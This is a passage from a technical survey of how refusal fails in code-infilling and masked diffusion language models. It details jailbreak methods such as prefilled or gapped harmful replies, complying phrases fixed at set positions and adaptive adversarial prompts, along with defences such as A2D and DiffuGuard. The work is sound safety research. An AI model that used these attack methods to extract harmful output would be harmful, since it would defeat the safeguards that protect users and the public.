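Pretraining probably explains part of the gain. Public code repositories contain many records of edits that show the old and new versions together, so models have already been trained on text in a similar format. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring the perplexity of the correct code with each kind of prompt (lower is better). For the Qwen base model, perplexity was 3.89 with search-and-replace and between 4.98 and 6.15 with plain requests.

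To close the remaining gap, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen base model on 20,000 search-and-replace examples, 60,000 general coding instructions and 100 safety examples. The resulting model, SRI-Coder-32B, scored 57.6% on CrossCodeEval, slightly above the base model. It also scored higher than the base model on three of the other four completion tests and about the same on the fourth (69.9% against 70.0%). Generating its replies took about as long as ordinary infilling.

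But the safety table doesn't include SRI-Coder. The low attack success rates are for the standard instruction-tuned models, which complete code less accurately than their base versions. SRI-Coder was fine-tuned from the base model, and its training data included only 100 safety examples, so it may not refuse as reliably. Zhang and colleagues have therefore shown that models using search-and-replace can have low attack success rates, and that they can match a base model's accuracy, but not that one model can do both.

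Search-and-replace also works badly for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 43.8% on CrossCodeEval with plain requests but only 6.8% with search-and-replace, because it often failed to follow the format. Small models also have trouble with the method. On SAFIM, a test made from programming problems, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of SRI-Coder averaged 25.3%, compared with 35.0% for its base model with infilling markers. Weak results from small models matter because completion tools have to respond quickly, and small models are faster.

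Another remedy, suggested by the coverage account, is to keep the markers and include them in safety training. Developers could train the model on harmful files with a gap, where the correct completion is either empty or a short comment declining to continue. They would also need to train it on harmless security code, such as a virus scanner, to limit over-refusal. No published test of this seems to exist.

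### Current completion tools

The 2024 Copilot results come from a system that GitHub has since replaced. Cheng and colleagues tested a version built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that Copilot used GPT-4.1 for completions by default in 2025. GitHub's public *Application card* for inline suggestions now describes fine-tuned models specialised for the task.

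The card lists several protections. The model predicts the next edit within a limited part of the file and must return only code edits. A system prompt sets out content policies and requires a fixed refusal for requests that may break them. Separate filters then check for harmful content and insecure code. When the underlying model changes, GitHub tests the new one with adversarial prompts and compares its results with those of the version in use. The card doesn't include the results.

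This design resembles search-and-replace more than classic infilling, since the model edits a region of the file and has instructions for when to refuse. The card doesn't make clear whether the model still uses infilling markers internally. The fixed refusal could supply some of what a bare infilling prompt lacks, but a model that had only learned to continue code might not follow the instruction.

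Unlike refusal training, filters don't depend on the model having learned to decline. In an earlier explanation, GitHub says that Copilot shortens or discards suggestions that fail its checks, which include one for toxic language. Cheng and colleagues point out that the need for fast suggestions leaves little time for such checks, and found that the tools of 2024 relied mainly on detecting sensitive words.

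A test of the finished product measures the model and its filters together. If Copilot now produced no harmful suggestions, the model might have learned to refuse while infilling, or a filter might have removed the harmful suggestions it wrote. In the second case, another tool running the same weights without the filter might still produce them.

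## Parallel decoding in masked diffusion models

An infilling code model can read the text on both sides of a gap, but it still generates the missing text from left to right. A masked diffusion model has no built-in order for generating tokens. Its partial replies contain gaps, and the inference procedure determines where they are.

### Training on random gaps

Training takes a complete text and hides part of it. For an example reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the software draws a masking rate $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then replaces each token of the reply with a mask with probability $\lambda$. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible ones. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $y_{\bar M}$ the visible text, the loss is

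$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\lambda,\,M}\Big[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{\bar M})\Big]$$

The factor $1/\lambda$ compensates for the smaller number of predictions at low masking rates.

This loss trains the model on a huge range of partial replies, but most of them come up very rarely. In a reply of 128 tokens, every number of visible tokens from 0 to 128 is equally likely, and so is every choice of positions for a given number. The chance that only the first token is visible is $1/(129 \times 128)$, or about 1 in 16,500, and the chance that exactly the first eight are visible is about 1 in 180 trillion. A left-to-right model trains on every opening of every example, whereas a masked diffusion model has to generalize to a given pattern of gaps from similar ones.

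The developers of LLaDA and Dream, the two open model families used in most of this research, have not published their safety training, as Jeung and colleagues point out. If they trained on ordinary refusals with this loss, the training data included refusals with every kind of gap but no partial replies that already contained harmful text. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason that refusal tends to fail once harmful tokens appear partway through decoding.

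### Decoding by confidence

The decoding loop works as follows:

1. The model predicts a distribution for every masked position, and the software picks a token for each, usually the most probable one.
2. The software commits a few of these tokens, which means that they stay in place from then on.
3. It turns the other predictions back into masks. This is called remasking.
4. The model predicts the remaining positions again, now with the committed tokens in view, and the loop continues until no masks are left.

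With 128 tokens and 32 steps, the decoding loop commits four tokens per step. Most models use low-confidence remasking, which commits the tokens with the highest probabilities. Random remasking commits tokens at random positions instead. Many systems also divide the reply into blocks and finish them one at a time from left to right, committing the tokens within each block in any order.

If the model's predictions were exact and the software sampled one token at a time, every fixed order would give the same distribution of replies, by the chain rule. This no longer holds when the software samples several tokens in the same step, because it draws each one independently of the others. Suppose the first two tokens of a reply both belong to a refusal with probability 0.9 and both belong to a compliant answer with probability 0.1. Sampling them one after the other never mixes the two, but sampling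 them in the same step gives two refusal tokens with probability 0.81, two compliant tokens with probability 0.01, and one of each with probability 0.18.

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) observed a conflict of this sort inside LLaDA. On adversarial prompts, one of the model's later layers gave high probabilities to refusal tokens at some positions and compliance tokens at others. By the output layer, the predictions had usually shifted towards either refusal or compliance.

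### Closing the mismatch

Training hides tokens at random, but decoding reveals them in an order that depends on the model's confidence. He, Renz and colleagues (2025) call this the training-inference divide in *MDPO*. At each decoding step, the model predicts all the masked tokens, producing a complete draft, and the software then remasks most of them. One symptom of the divide is that an earlier draft can have the right answer even though the final one is wrong. When LLaDA decoded the whole reply as one block, its final answer was right for 18.2% of problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For another 9.8%, at least one earlier draft had the right answer.

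MDPO trains the model with reinforcement learning on replies generated by the real decoding loop, and it scores the draft at every step. Let $r_t$ be the reward for the draft at step $t$, with steps counting down to 0. The score is

$$s_t = r_t - r_{t+1} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} r_j$$

The first two terms measure the improvement over the previous draft, and the last is the average reward of the drafts that follow. A right draft that follows a wrong one scores 2 if all later drafts are right and 1 if they are all wrong. Training then compares each score with the scores at the same step in other replies to the same prompt.

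After 100 weight updates, with blocks of 128 tokens and 256 steps, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 42.8% on MATH-500 and from 20.7% to 70.7% on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of updates reached 41.8% and 28.6%, so matching the decoding loop made a large difference only on Countdown.

He and colleagues also trained one version of the model on replies decoded in blocks and another on replies decoded all at once. Each version improved most under the procedure it had trained on and often got worse under the other. A mixture of the two gave more balanced results. The coverage account would predict this, although the tasks were mathematical and didn't test safety.

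However, matching training to decoding can backfire. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained small models to add 32-digit numbers, a task where the right order for filling in the digits is known. When the digits in a column add to 9, the column passes on whatever carry comes in from the right. After a long run of such columns, the next digit depends on a carry from far away, so the safe order is to fill in the lowest digits first. A model that decodes by confidence may fill in the digit after the run early, on a guess that is right for most ordinary sums.

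Kim and No compared random masking with two methods that bring training closer to confidence decoding. PUMA trains on partial answers whose visible positions were chosen by confidence. PAPL keeps random masks but gives more weight to tokens the model already finds easy. The shares of sums answered correctly were:

| Training | Ordinary sums, by confidence | Long carries, by confidence | Long carries, lowest digit first |
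|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The PUMA model could still solve every long sum when it decoded the digits in the right order, but it was much more likely to use the wrong order than a model trained with random masking. It committed the digit at the end of a chain before any digit in the chain in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% after training with random masking. All 751 of these early digits matched the local guess, which was wrong 310 times. LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter base model showed the same weakness. It failed 8.5% of 200 long sums when it decoded by confidence and none when it started with the lowest digit.

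The two methods also made a maze task and a nested arithmetic task harder, while PUMA raised Sudoku accuracy from 62.9% to 75.3%. Kim and No recommend keeping random masking as the foundation of training because it prepares a model for decoding orders that the usual decoder rarely follows.

On Countdown, PUMA lowered the share of valid solutions from 53.0% to 31.7%, whereas MDPO greatly improved results on the same kind of puzzle. The models were very different, since Kim and No trained theirs from scratch with 17.8 million parameters, but the training data also differed. PUMA copies the decoder's choice of positions and fills them with correct tokens, so the model still never trains on its own mistakes. MDPO uses the model's own drafts, including the mistakes, which makes it closer to DAgger.

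Neither paper measures refusal. If their results carry over to refusal, training refusals only on partial replies from one decoding order could make a model safer under that order but less safe under others.

### Models in use

In 2025, the *MDPO* paper listed Mercury Coder, Google's Gemini Diffusion and Seed Diffusion as recent diffusion language models. Gemini Diffusion had no public API when He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, so they entered their prompts by hand. By late July 2026, outside testers were also experimenting with the diffusion model DiffusionGemma (*Inception in DiffusionGemma*). LLaDA2.0, an open masked diffusion model, scales to 100 billion parameters.

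Most of the safety measurements come from LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5, and Dream, which are much smaller open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These results may not apply to the commercial systems, which can have different decoding rules and separate filters.

### Refusal in released models

Jeung and colleagues tested LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 for shallow alignment by comparing them with the LLaDA base model on 150 harmful answers. They used the same KL divergence measure as Qi and colleagues, but revealed the tokens of each answer left to right, by confidence or in random order. In all three orders, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. In random order, an early token can be anywhere in the reply, so the decay must depend more on how much harmful text was already in place than on the position of the next token.

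The divergence could decline somewhat even in a safe model, because a nearly complete text leaves little doubt about the remaining words. But in a version of LLaDA-1.5 with Jeung and colleagues' own safety training, the divergence stayed large as the steps went on, so the decline in the released models was not inevitable.

They also ran the same weights in five decoding orders. Under one standard adversarial test, the attack success rates were:

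| Decoding order | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3% | 72.5% | 19.4% |
| Right to left | 76.9% | 74.4% | 0.6% |
| Highest confidence first | 76.3% | 70.0% | 11.3% |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0% | 75.6% | 18.8% |
| Random | 73.1% | 75.0% | 11.3% |

For the two LLaDA models, decoding order made almost no difference. The percentages look like fractions of only 160 prompts, so a gap of five or six points could be noise. Refusal generalized across inference procedures in the sense that it was equally weak in all of them. A plausible reason is that random masking favours no particular order. The comparison covers only adversarial prompts, though, so it doesn't show whether refusal of plain requests is equally stable.

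Dream's 0.6% in right-to-left order is weak evidence of safety because the model mostly produced end-of-text tokens. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to Dream's weights starting from Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, which probably makes backward generation unstable. On a second adversarial test, Dream's rate was 49.4% from left to right, 11.9% in random order and zero from right to left. The low figure for random order might have the same cause. Running harmless prompts in each order would show how much of Dream's apparent safety comes from failing to answer at all.

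The length of the reply also matters. A masked diffusion model starts with a preset number of masks, and attack success on the released LLaDA-1.5 fell consistently as this number got smaller. Jeung and colleagues used 512 tokens for their main tests because that length gave high attack success, while *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* used 128. On the same adversarial test, with requests from the same benchmark, Jeung and colleagues report 77.5% attack success for LLaDA, and *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports 33%. The two papers also used different judges, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

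### When a token is committed and where it stands

A left-to-right model generates the first token of a reply before the others, so nobody can tell whether that token matters because it was generated early or because it is at the start of the reply. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used masked diffusion models to separate these two explanations.

When LLaDA and Dream refused under ordinary decoding, typical refusal words appeared within the first 8% of decoding steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Of LLaDA's safe replies to one set of harmful requests, 97.4% followed the same stock pattern. Ordinary decoding therefore determines refusal early and at the start of the reply, much as a left-to-right model does.

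Wang and colleagues then fixed a short phrase in place before decoding began, at one of five positions in a 128-token reply, and let the model fill in the rest. They gave the safety-trained models a complying phrase and the base models a refusing one. The attack success rates, by how far into the reply the phrase stood, were:

| Model and phrase | No phrase | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
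| LLaDA, complying | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, complying | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusing | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The fixed phrase had the most effect at the start of the reply, but it made LLaDA much less safe even when placed three-quarters of the way through. The model conditions on the phrase at every step, including when it fills in the opening. In one example, LLaDA's reply opened with a refusal but gave harmful instructions after the fixed phrase, so an opening refusal doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is safe.

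LLaDA and Dream had almost the same attack success rate, 1.3% and 1.9%, when no phrase was inserted in the reply. With a complying phrase in the middle of the reply, the rate was 38.3% for LLaDA and 5.1% for Dream. As with supplied openings in left-to-right models, the ordinary refusal rate was a poor predictor of how a model would continue a partial reply that its safety training had not covered.

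This experiment varies position but always fixes the phrase at the start of decoding. To vary the timing, Wang and colleagues let decoding run normally until a chosen step, then committed any refusing word that was the model's top prediction at a masked position. Doing this in the first few steps made the base models safer, but the benefit faded after about step 8. For the safety-trained models, the benefit had mostly disappeared by steps 16 to 32.

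The fading has two possible causes. A refusing word may have less influence when more of the reply is already in place. Later steps also have fewer masks left, so the rule commits a refusing word less often. Li and colleagues avoided the second problem by forcing a refusing word into the first position whatever the model predicted. Over 64 steps, doing this earlier reduced attack success on adversarial prompts more, so timing matters even when the position is the same.

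Together, the experiments support the prediction that the earliest tokens have the most influence when tokens stay fixed once written. In these models, "earliest" can mean decoded first or placed first in the text, and a token that is both has the strongest effect.

### How refusals get lost

If an early refusing word is so effective, why does the ordinary loop fail to commit one? Wang and colleagues tracked the first 16 positions of each reply and recorded a refusal signal whenever a refusing token was the top prediction at one of them, even if the software later remasked it. The results were:

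| | Signal appeared | Refusing token committed | Longest unbroken signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe replies | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe replies | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe replies | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe replies | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

On this evidence, the models considered refusing in nearly every unsafe reply, but the signal faded before the software committed it.

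The 98% is probably too high, because the list of refusing tokens is broad. Wang and colleagues built the list by finding tokens that safety training had made more probable on harmful prompts, then removing those that were also common on harmless ones. But their harmless prompts were programming problems, so the list for LLaDA still includes "but", "information" and "provide", which are rare in code and common in helpful prose. Some of the signals in unsafe replies may therefore have been ordinary words. The list's breadth less easily explains the differences in commitment and duration between safe and unsafe replies, since the same list applied to both.

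Their remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, changes only the decoding loop. It watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps and commits the most likely refusing token at a position if all of the following hold for three steps in a row:

- The refusing tokens there have a total probability above a threshold, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.
- That total exceeds the probability of a short list of complying tokens by at least 0.1 percentage points.
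- At least one refusing token is among the ten most likely candidates.

The rule can commit at most two tokens per reply. Because the thresholds are so low, it can turn a token that ordinary decoding would almost never choose into a permanent part of the text. The effect on attack success with plain harmful requests was modest:

| Test set | LLaDA, standard | LLaDA, with the rule | Dream, standard | Dream, with the rule |
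|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |

The rise for LLaDA on StrongREJECT amounts to one extra prompt. On an adaptive adversarial test, which adjusts its prompts in response to the model's replies, the rule lowered the attack success rate against LLaDA from 48% to 36%. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification fell by half a point or less. Over-refusal is the obvious risk of committing refusing tokens at such low probabilities, and these tasks are a weak check for it because they contain few harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

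In the fixed-phrase experiment, placing a whole refusing phrase at the front of the reply cut the LLaDA base model's rate from 86.3% to 7.7%. The rule commits only one or two words, and only when the signal lasts. It left most of LLaDA's unsafe replies on HarmBench unsafe, so rescuing faded signals can fix only part of the problem.

### Can diffusion sampling protect?

Some researchers have found that diffusion makes models safer. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* tested LLaDA-1.5 with an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective prompts. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B in earlier work. LLaDA-1.5's early drafts often contained fragments of a compliant answer, which were replaced by a refusal in later drafts.

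To explain this, He and colleagues define a safety distance $D_t$, the probability that a reply drawn at step $t$ is unsafe. They assume that each step shrinks it by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1, so that after steps $t^*$ down to 1

$$D_0 \le D_{t^*} \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t$$

If the factor were 0.95 at every step, an unsafe probability of 80% would fall to about 16% after 32 steps. For LLaDA-1.5 on 100 harmful requests, the estimated distance did fall over the steps.

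The formula assumes the shrinking, so it describes this trend but doesn't explain it. The estimate also counts a draft as safe only if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. An early draft may be too garbled to contain one, so the distance could fall as the text becomes readable, even if the final output was always going to be a refusal.

The comparison with Llama is also weak evidence about the sampler because the two models have different weights and different safety training. He et al. made LLaDA-1.5 decode strictly from left to right in this test, to match the conditions the attack was designed for, so the 16% can't be due to a flexible decoding order.

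The paper also shows that the protection has limits. Against one kind of adversarial prompt, the distance stayed high throughout decoding. Attack success reached 87% for LLaDA-1.5 and 33% for Dream on JailbreakBench, and Gemini Diffusion produced unsafe output for five of ten prompts.

This suppression and the fading refusals in *Beyond Token Positions* may be the same process. LLaDA's standard loop never changes a committed token, so a complying fragment that disappears must have been a tentative prediction that the software remasked. Tentative refusals disappear in the same way. Repeated prediction seems to strengthen whichever response is already more likely, refusal or compliance, and remove traces of the other. This favours refusal when a harmful request is easy to refuse, and harmful compliance when the prompt already makes compliance more likely.

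Remasking rules affect which side gets committed first. Li and colleagues found that low-confidence remasking makes LLaDA less safe on adversarial prompts than a rule with some randomness, because confident complying tokens crowd out slightly less confident refusing ones. More randomness also raised the perplexity of the text, a sign of lower quality. Their compromise ranks each candidate token by

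$$(1-\alpha_n)\cdot \text{confidence} + \alpha_n \cdot R, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\Big(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big)$$

where $R$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ is the current step and $N$ the total. Randomness is strongest at the start, when safety is usually decided, and falls to zero by the last step. Suppose a complying token at one position has confidence 0.9, a refusing token at another has 0.7, and the software can commit only one of them. Without randomness the complying token always wins. With $\alpha_n = 0.5$, the refusing token wins 32% of the time.

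The random ranking mostly reduced attack success only slightly. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, it lowered the rate from 24.0% to 21.0% for LLaDA and from 3.3% to 2.4% for Dream. Against two other attacks, which insert part of a harmful reply before decoding, it lowered LLaDA's rate by less than four points. It changed Dream's rate by about one point against one of these attacks but lowered it from 99.2% to 80.2% against the other. The full DiffuGuard method lowered average attack success across four models and six kinds of attack from 47.9% to 27.8%, but on the partly written replies, most of the improvement came from a second component, which reopens committed tokens. The paper's abstract reports a rate of 14.7%, which also requires a safety reminder in the prompt.

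Jeung and colleagues compared decoding orders and found no clear evidence that random order is safer. Switching from confidence-based to random order lowered the attack success rate against LLaDA by 3.2 points on one adversarial test and raised it by 1.8 points on another. A true benefit of three points would be hard to detect with so few prompts, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict. But neither provides evidence that the choice of remasking rule can make an unsafe model safe.

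In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared left-to-right and diffusion sampling and concluded that the choice plays a central role in safety, distinct from what the model has learned. This supports treating the harmful-reply rate as a function of both the weights and the decoding procedure. The results for LLaDA and Dream suggest that whether diffusion is safer depends on the prompt and on what is already in the reply.

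Rahimi and colleagues also track a refusal signal in the model's internal activations at each step. Some harmful replies show what they call incomplete internal recovery, which is not visible in the text. This resembles the refusals that Wang and colleagues saw appear and fade among the top predictions. A detector built on the internal signal worked on previously unseen attacks, with less than a hundredth of the extra computation of existing defences.

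A cleaner test of parallel decoding would run the same weights on the same requests and change only the number of tokens committed per step. If attack success rose as that number increased from one to eight, a likely cause would be that the model was committing contradictory tokens together. Repeating the test on harmless prompts would show whether committing more tokens per step makes the text worse in general.

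### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a left-to-right model's activations mediates refusal. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar direction in masked diffusion models. They ran each model once on contrasting sets of prompts, without responses, and extracted a direction from the difference in activations between the sets. They then altered the activations along that direction at every decoding step, leaving the sampling procedure unchanged. They found that refusal in several masked diffusion models depended on a consistent, low-dimensional structure in the activations.

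Refusal therefore seems to have a similar internal basis in both types of model, though they generate text differently. Because the direction comes from the prompt alone, the model has the information it needs to refuse before the sampler commits any token. That would fit Rahimi and colleagues' distinction between what a model has learned and how the sampler uses it. Measuring the direction during the unsafe replies in Wang and colleagues' experiment could show where refusal fails. If the direction stayed strong while refusing words became less likely, a better rule for committing tokens might be enough to fix the problem. If it weakened as complying tokens filled the reply, the model would also need training on such partial replies.

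## Infilling in masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models fill gaps at every step of ordinary decoding, so they can complete a partly written text without the markers and rearrangement that a left-to-right model needs. The user supplies the surrounding text, the software puts masks in the gaps, and the usual decoding loop replaces the masks with words. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) gives the examples of rewriting a paragraph in the middle of an essay and reorganising a block of code.

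A partly written reply with gaps (a gapped reply) has the same form as a reply halfway through decoding, except that the model didn't write the visible tokens. If those tokens belong to a harmful answer, decoding starts from a partial reply that ordinary refusal training doesn't cover. As with supplied openings, $q$ in the coverage formula is 1. Ordinary refusal training gives very little protection against such inputs.

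### No obvious place for a refusal

A model trained on whole refusals learned to put them at the start of the reply, but in a reply with gaps, the start may already contain other text. The gaps also have fixed lengths. LLaDA's stock refusal takes about a dozen tokens, so it doesn't fit into a gap of five. Where it does fit, it sits between two pieces of an answer, and as with code, the text after the gap makes a written refusal much less probable. The standard loop never changes visible tokens, so the model can't remove the text that conflicts with a refusal.

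Training on randomly masked refusals doesn't solve this, because it gives the model no practice at interrupting a harmful answer that is partly there.

### Four kinds of further training

Jeung and colleagues gave released models four kinds of further training and tested each version on 160 harmful requests. Refusal training used harmful prompts paired with written refusals. Supervised tuning used only safe examples with helpful answers. Preference training used pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same prompt. The last method, A2D, trains the model to put an end-of-text token wherever harmful content would go. The attack success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

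| Further training | LLaDA, direct request | LLaDA, supplied opening | LLaDA, gapped reply | Dream, direct request | Dream, supplied opening | Dream, gapped reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Refusal training | 5.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Supervised tuning on safe data | 44.0% | 56.9% | 78.8% | 31.5% | 63.1% | 89.4% |
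| Preference training | 2.5% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| A2D | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Refusal training cut the success rate of attacks on LLaDA by about two-thirds when they used direct requests, but by only 3.3 percentage points when they gave the model a reply with gaps to fill. Dream, as released, gave almost no harmful replies to direct requests, but it produced harmful completions for 84.4% of the replies with gaps.

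Supervised tuning on safe data made both models much less safe on direct requests, probably because it trained them to answer helpfully and never showed them a refusal. It had little effect on gapped replies, where attack success was already about 80%.

Preference training greatly reduced attack success when the attack supplied the opening of the reply. When the attack supplied a reply with gaps for the model to fill, it still succeeded 45.0% of the time on LLaDA and 68.1% on Dream. The rate for LLaDA-1.5 was 72.5%. An improvement on one kind of partial reply that training did not cover therefore does not necessarily carry over to another.

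Preference training lowered attack success only partway, even though it included harmful replies with gaps. A masked diffusion model can't easily compute the probability of a whole reply, so the method estimates it by masking the reply at random and measuring how well the model predicts the hidden tokens. For the harmful reply in each pair, the loss makes those tokens less probable. But as with preference training in left-to-right models, it doesn't teach the model what to write in their place. The training data had relevant partial replies but no correct answers for them, which may be why attack success didn't fall further.

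A2D's results show that the harmful text supplied by the user was rarely enough on its own to make the automatic judge flag a reply. When A2D left the gaps empty, the replies still contained that text, and the judge flagged almost none of them.

### Training the model to leave gaps empty

A2D builds on the standard training procedure for masked diffusion models and changes only the correct answer for some examples:

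1. The software picks a prompt and a reply. The reply is either a harmful answer or a safe one, and some of the safe replies respond to harmful prompts.
2. It draws a masking rate at random, almost uniformly between 0 and 1, and hides each token of the reply with that probability.
3. If the reply is harmful, the correct answer at every masked position is the end-of-text token. If the reply is safe, the correct answer is the original token.
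4. The model predicts the masked positions, and training raises the probability of the correct answers.

If a harmful reply has ten tokens and the software masks the third, fourth and eighth, the model learns to predict an end-of-text token in each of those three places. The other seven tokens remain visible as context, and the model does not learn to write them. In symbols, the target at masked position $i$ is

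$$y_i^* = \begin{cases} \text{end of text} & \text{if the reply } y \text{ is harmful} \\ y_i & \text{if it is safe} \end{cases}$$

The end-of-text token fits into a gap of any length, even a single token, so the model can refuse without room for a sentence. Training on safe replies keeps the model from ending every text early. Safe replies to harmful prompts also teach it to consider the words already in the reply as well as the request.

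The paper's main text mentions 30,000 training examples, but its appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful replies. Per step, the training takes about as much computation as refusal training and a third as much as preference training.

### Coverage of every stage and order

A2D draws its masking rate uniformly, as these models' ordinary training does, so every number of visible tokens is equally likely and any set of positions can be masked. Its training can therefore include any stage of any decoding order. With a fixed rate, every pattern would still be possible, but some would almost never occur. For a 128-token reply, a uniform rate leaves 20 or fewer tokens masked in about 16% of training examples. With a fixed rate of one half, the number masked is nearly always between 40 and 90, so the model would almost never train on a harmful reply that was nearly complete.

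Training still includes only a tiny share of the possible patterns. Ten passes over 1,733 harmful replies give about 17,000 masked versions, and their gaps are scattered, while a real gap usually covers a run of neighbouring words. The method therefore depends on the model generalizing across different patterns of gaps. It seems to do so, because attack success was close to zero for all three models on a harder version of the gapped-reply test that left much less to fill in.

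The results also held across decoding orders. In the five orders tested, attack success on gapped replies was between 76.9% and 84.4% for the released LLaDA and between 0.6% and 1.3% after A2D. For Dream, it fell from at least 80.6% to zero in every order. A2D's protection depended more on the order when the prompts were adaptive adversarial ones. Attack success on LLaDA after A2D was 22.5% when decoding left to right and 8.8% when decoding right to left, although the released model was about equally unsafe in both orders.

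A2D differs from refusal training in both its training text and its target answer, so we can't tell from the main comparison which matters more. In a further experiment that helps to separate the two, Jeung and colleagues replaced the end-of-text token with a symbol new to the model, with "the" or with "claim". Attack success on gapped replies was still only 1.9% to 3.1%, compared with 1.3% for the end-of-text token. Training on harmful partial replies therefore seems to matter much more than the choice of token, as the coverage account predicts.

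The choice of token did affect general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, were 63.2% with the end-of-text token and between 55.3% and 60.5% with the others. Models already produce the end-of-text token often, as an end marker and as padding, so learning to produce it in one more situation probably disrupts their other abilities less.

### A built-in harm detector

Jeung and colleagues describe A2D as training an implicit classifier. Let $h(c)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to harm in the context $c$, which includes the prompt and all visible tokens. Then the model's predictions are approximately

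$$p(\text{end} \mid c) \approx h(c), \qquad p(v \mid c) \approx (1-h(c))\,p_{\text{gen}}(v \mid c)$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is its ordinary prediction for any other token $v$. If $h(c)$ is 0.9 and the best ordinary token would otherwise have probability 0.6, that token ends up with only 0.06, and the end-of-text token wins easily.

The formula also suggests that over-refusal is most likely where many different words would fit, as in open-ended prose. If the best ordinary token has probability $m$, the end-of-text token becomes the top choice once $h(c)$ exceeds $m/(1+m)$. This threshold is about 0.38 for $m = 0.6$ but only about 0.17 for $m = 0.2$, so a weak suspicion of harm could end the text when probability is spread over many words.

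The end-of-text probability can also save computation. One version checks this probability at the first masked position in the first step and stops if it is above a threshold. For LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals 6 times faster and caused false refusals on 1.6% of XSTest prompts. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more false refusals.

The idea also works in left-to-right models, at least against supplied openings. A simple version of A2D, which trained the model to end the text after a harmful opening, cut the success rate of attacks that supply such an opening from 47.5% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.3% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. It helped much less against adaptive adversarial prompts, where the rate fell from 11.9% to 11.3% for Qwen and from 42.5% to 29.4% for Llama. The benefit was greatest for the kind of partial reply that appeared in training.

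### Training a refusal into the middle

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) propose a different remedy called Middle-Token Safety Alignment. They argue that in these models, the middle of a reply matters more for safety than the start and is harder for an attacker to reach.

Xie and colleagues base the first claim on an experiment that fixed a phrase at different positions in LLaDA's replies to 100 harmful questions. Attack success rose as the phrase moved from the start towards the 160th token. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their fixed-phrase experiment, where a complying phrase was most effective at the start. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues used one set of phrases at the start and another in the middle, so position and wording changed together. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same, so their experiment is the better test of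 position.

For the second claim, Xie and colleagues searched for prompts that would make LLaDA write a chosen phrase at a chosen place. They succeeded 33% of the time at the start of the reply but only 2% of the time at the 30th token. They suggest that the middle is hard to control through the prompt because LLaDA tends to fill in its replies roughly from left to right. However, this protects the model only when the attacker controls nothing but the prompt. If an interface accepts replies with gaps, a user can put text in the middle directly.

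The training method uses reinforcement learning on the 20th to the 60th token of the reply:

1. The software picks a refusal sentence that finishes with an end-of-text token, and a harmful continuation.
2. It places each of them at every possible position in the window and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its tokens there.
3. It keeps the highest total for each and uses the difference as the reward.

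If $\ell_i(v)$ is the model's log-probability for token $v$ at position $i$, the score of a sentence $s$ and the reward are

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_k \sum_j \ell_{k+j-1}(s_j), \qquad R = \text{score}(s_{\text{safe}}) - \text{score}(s_{\text{harmful}})$$

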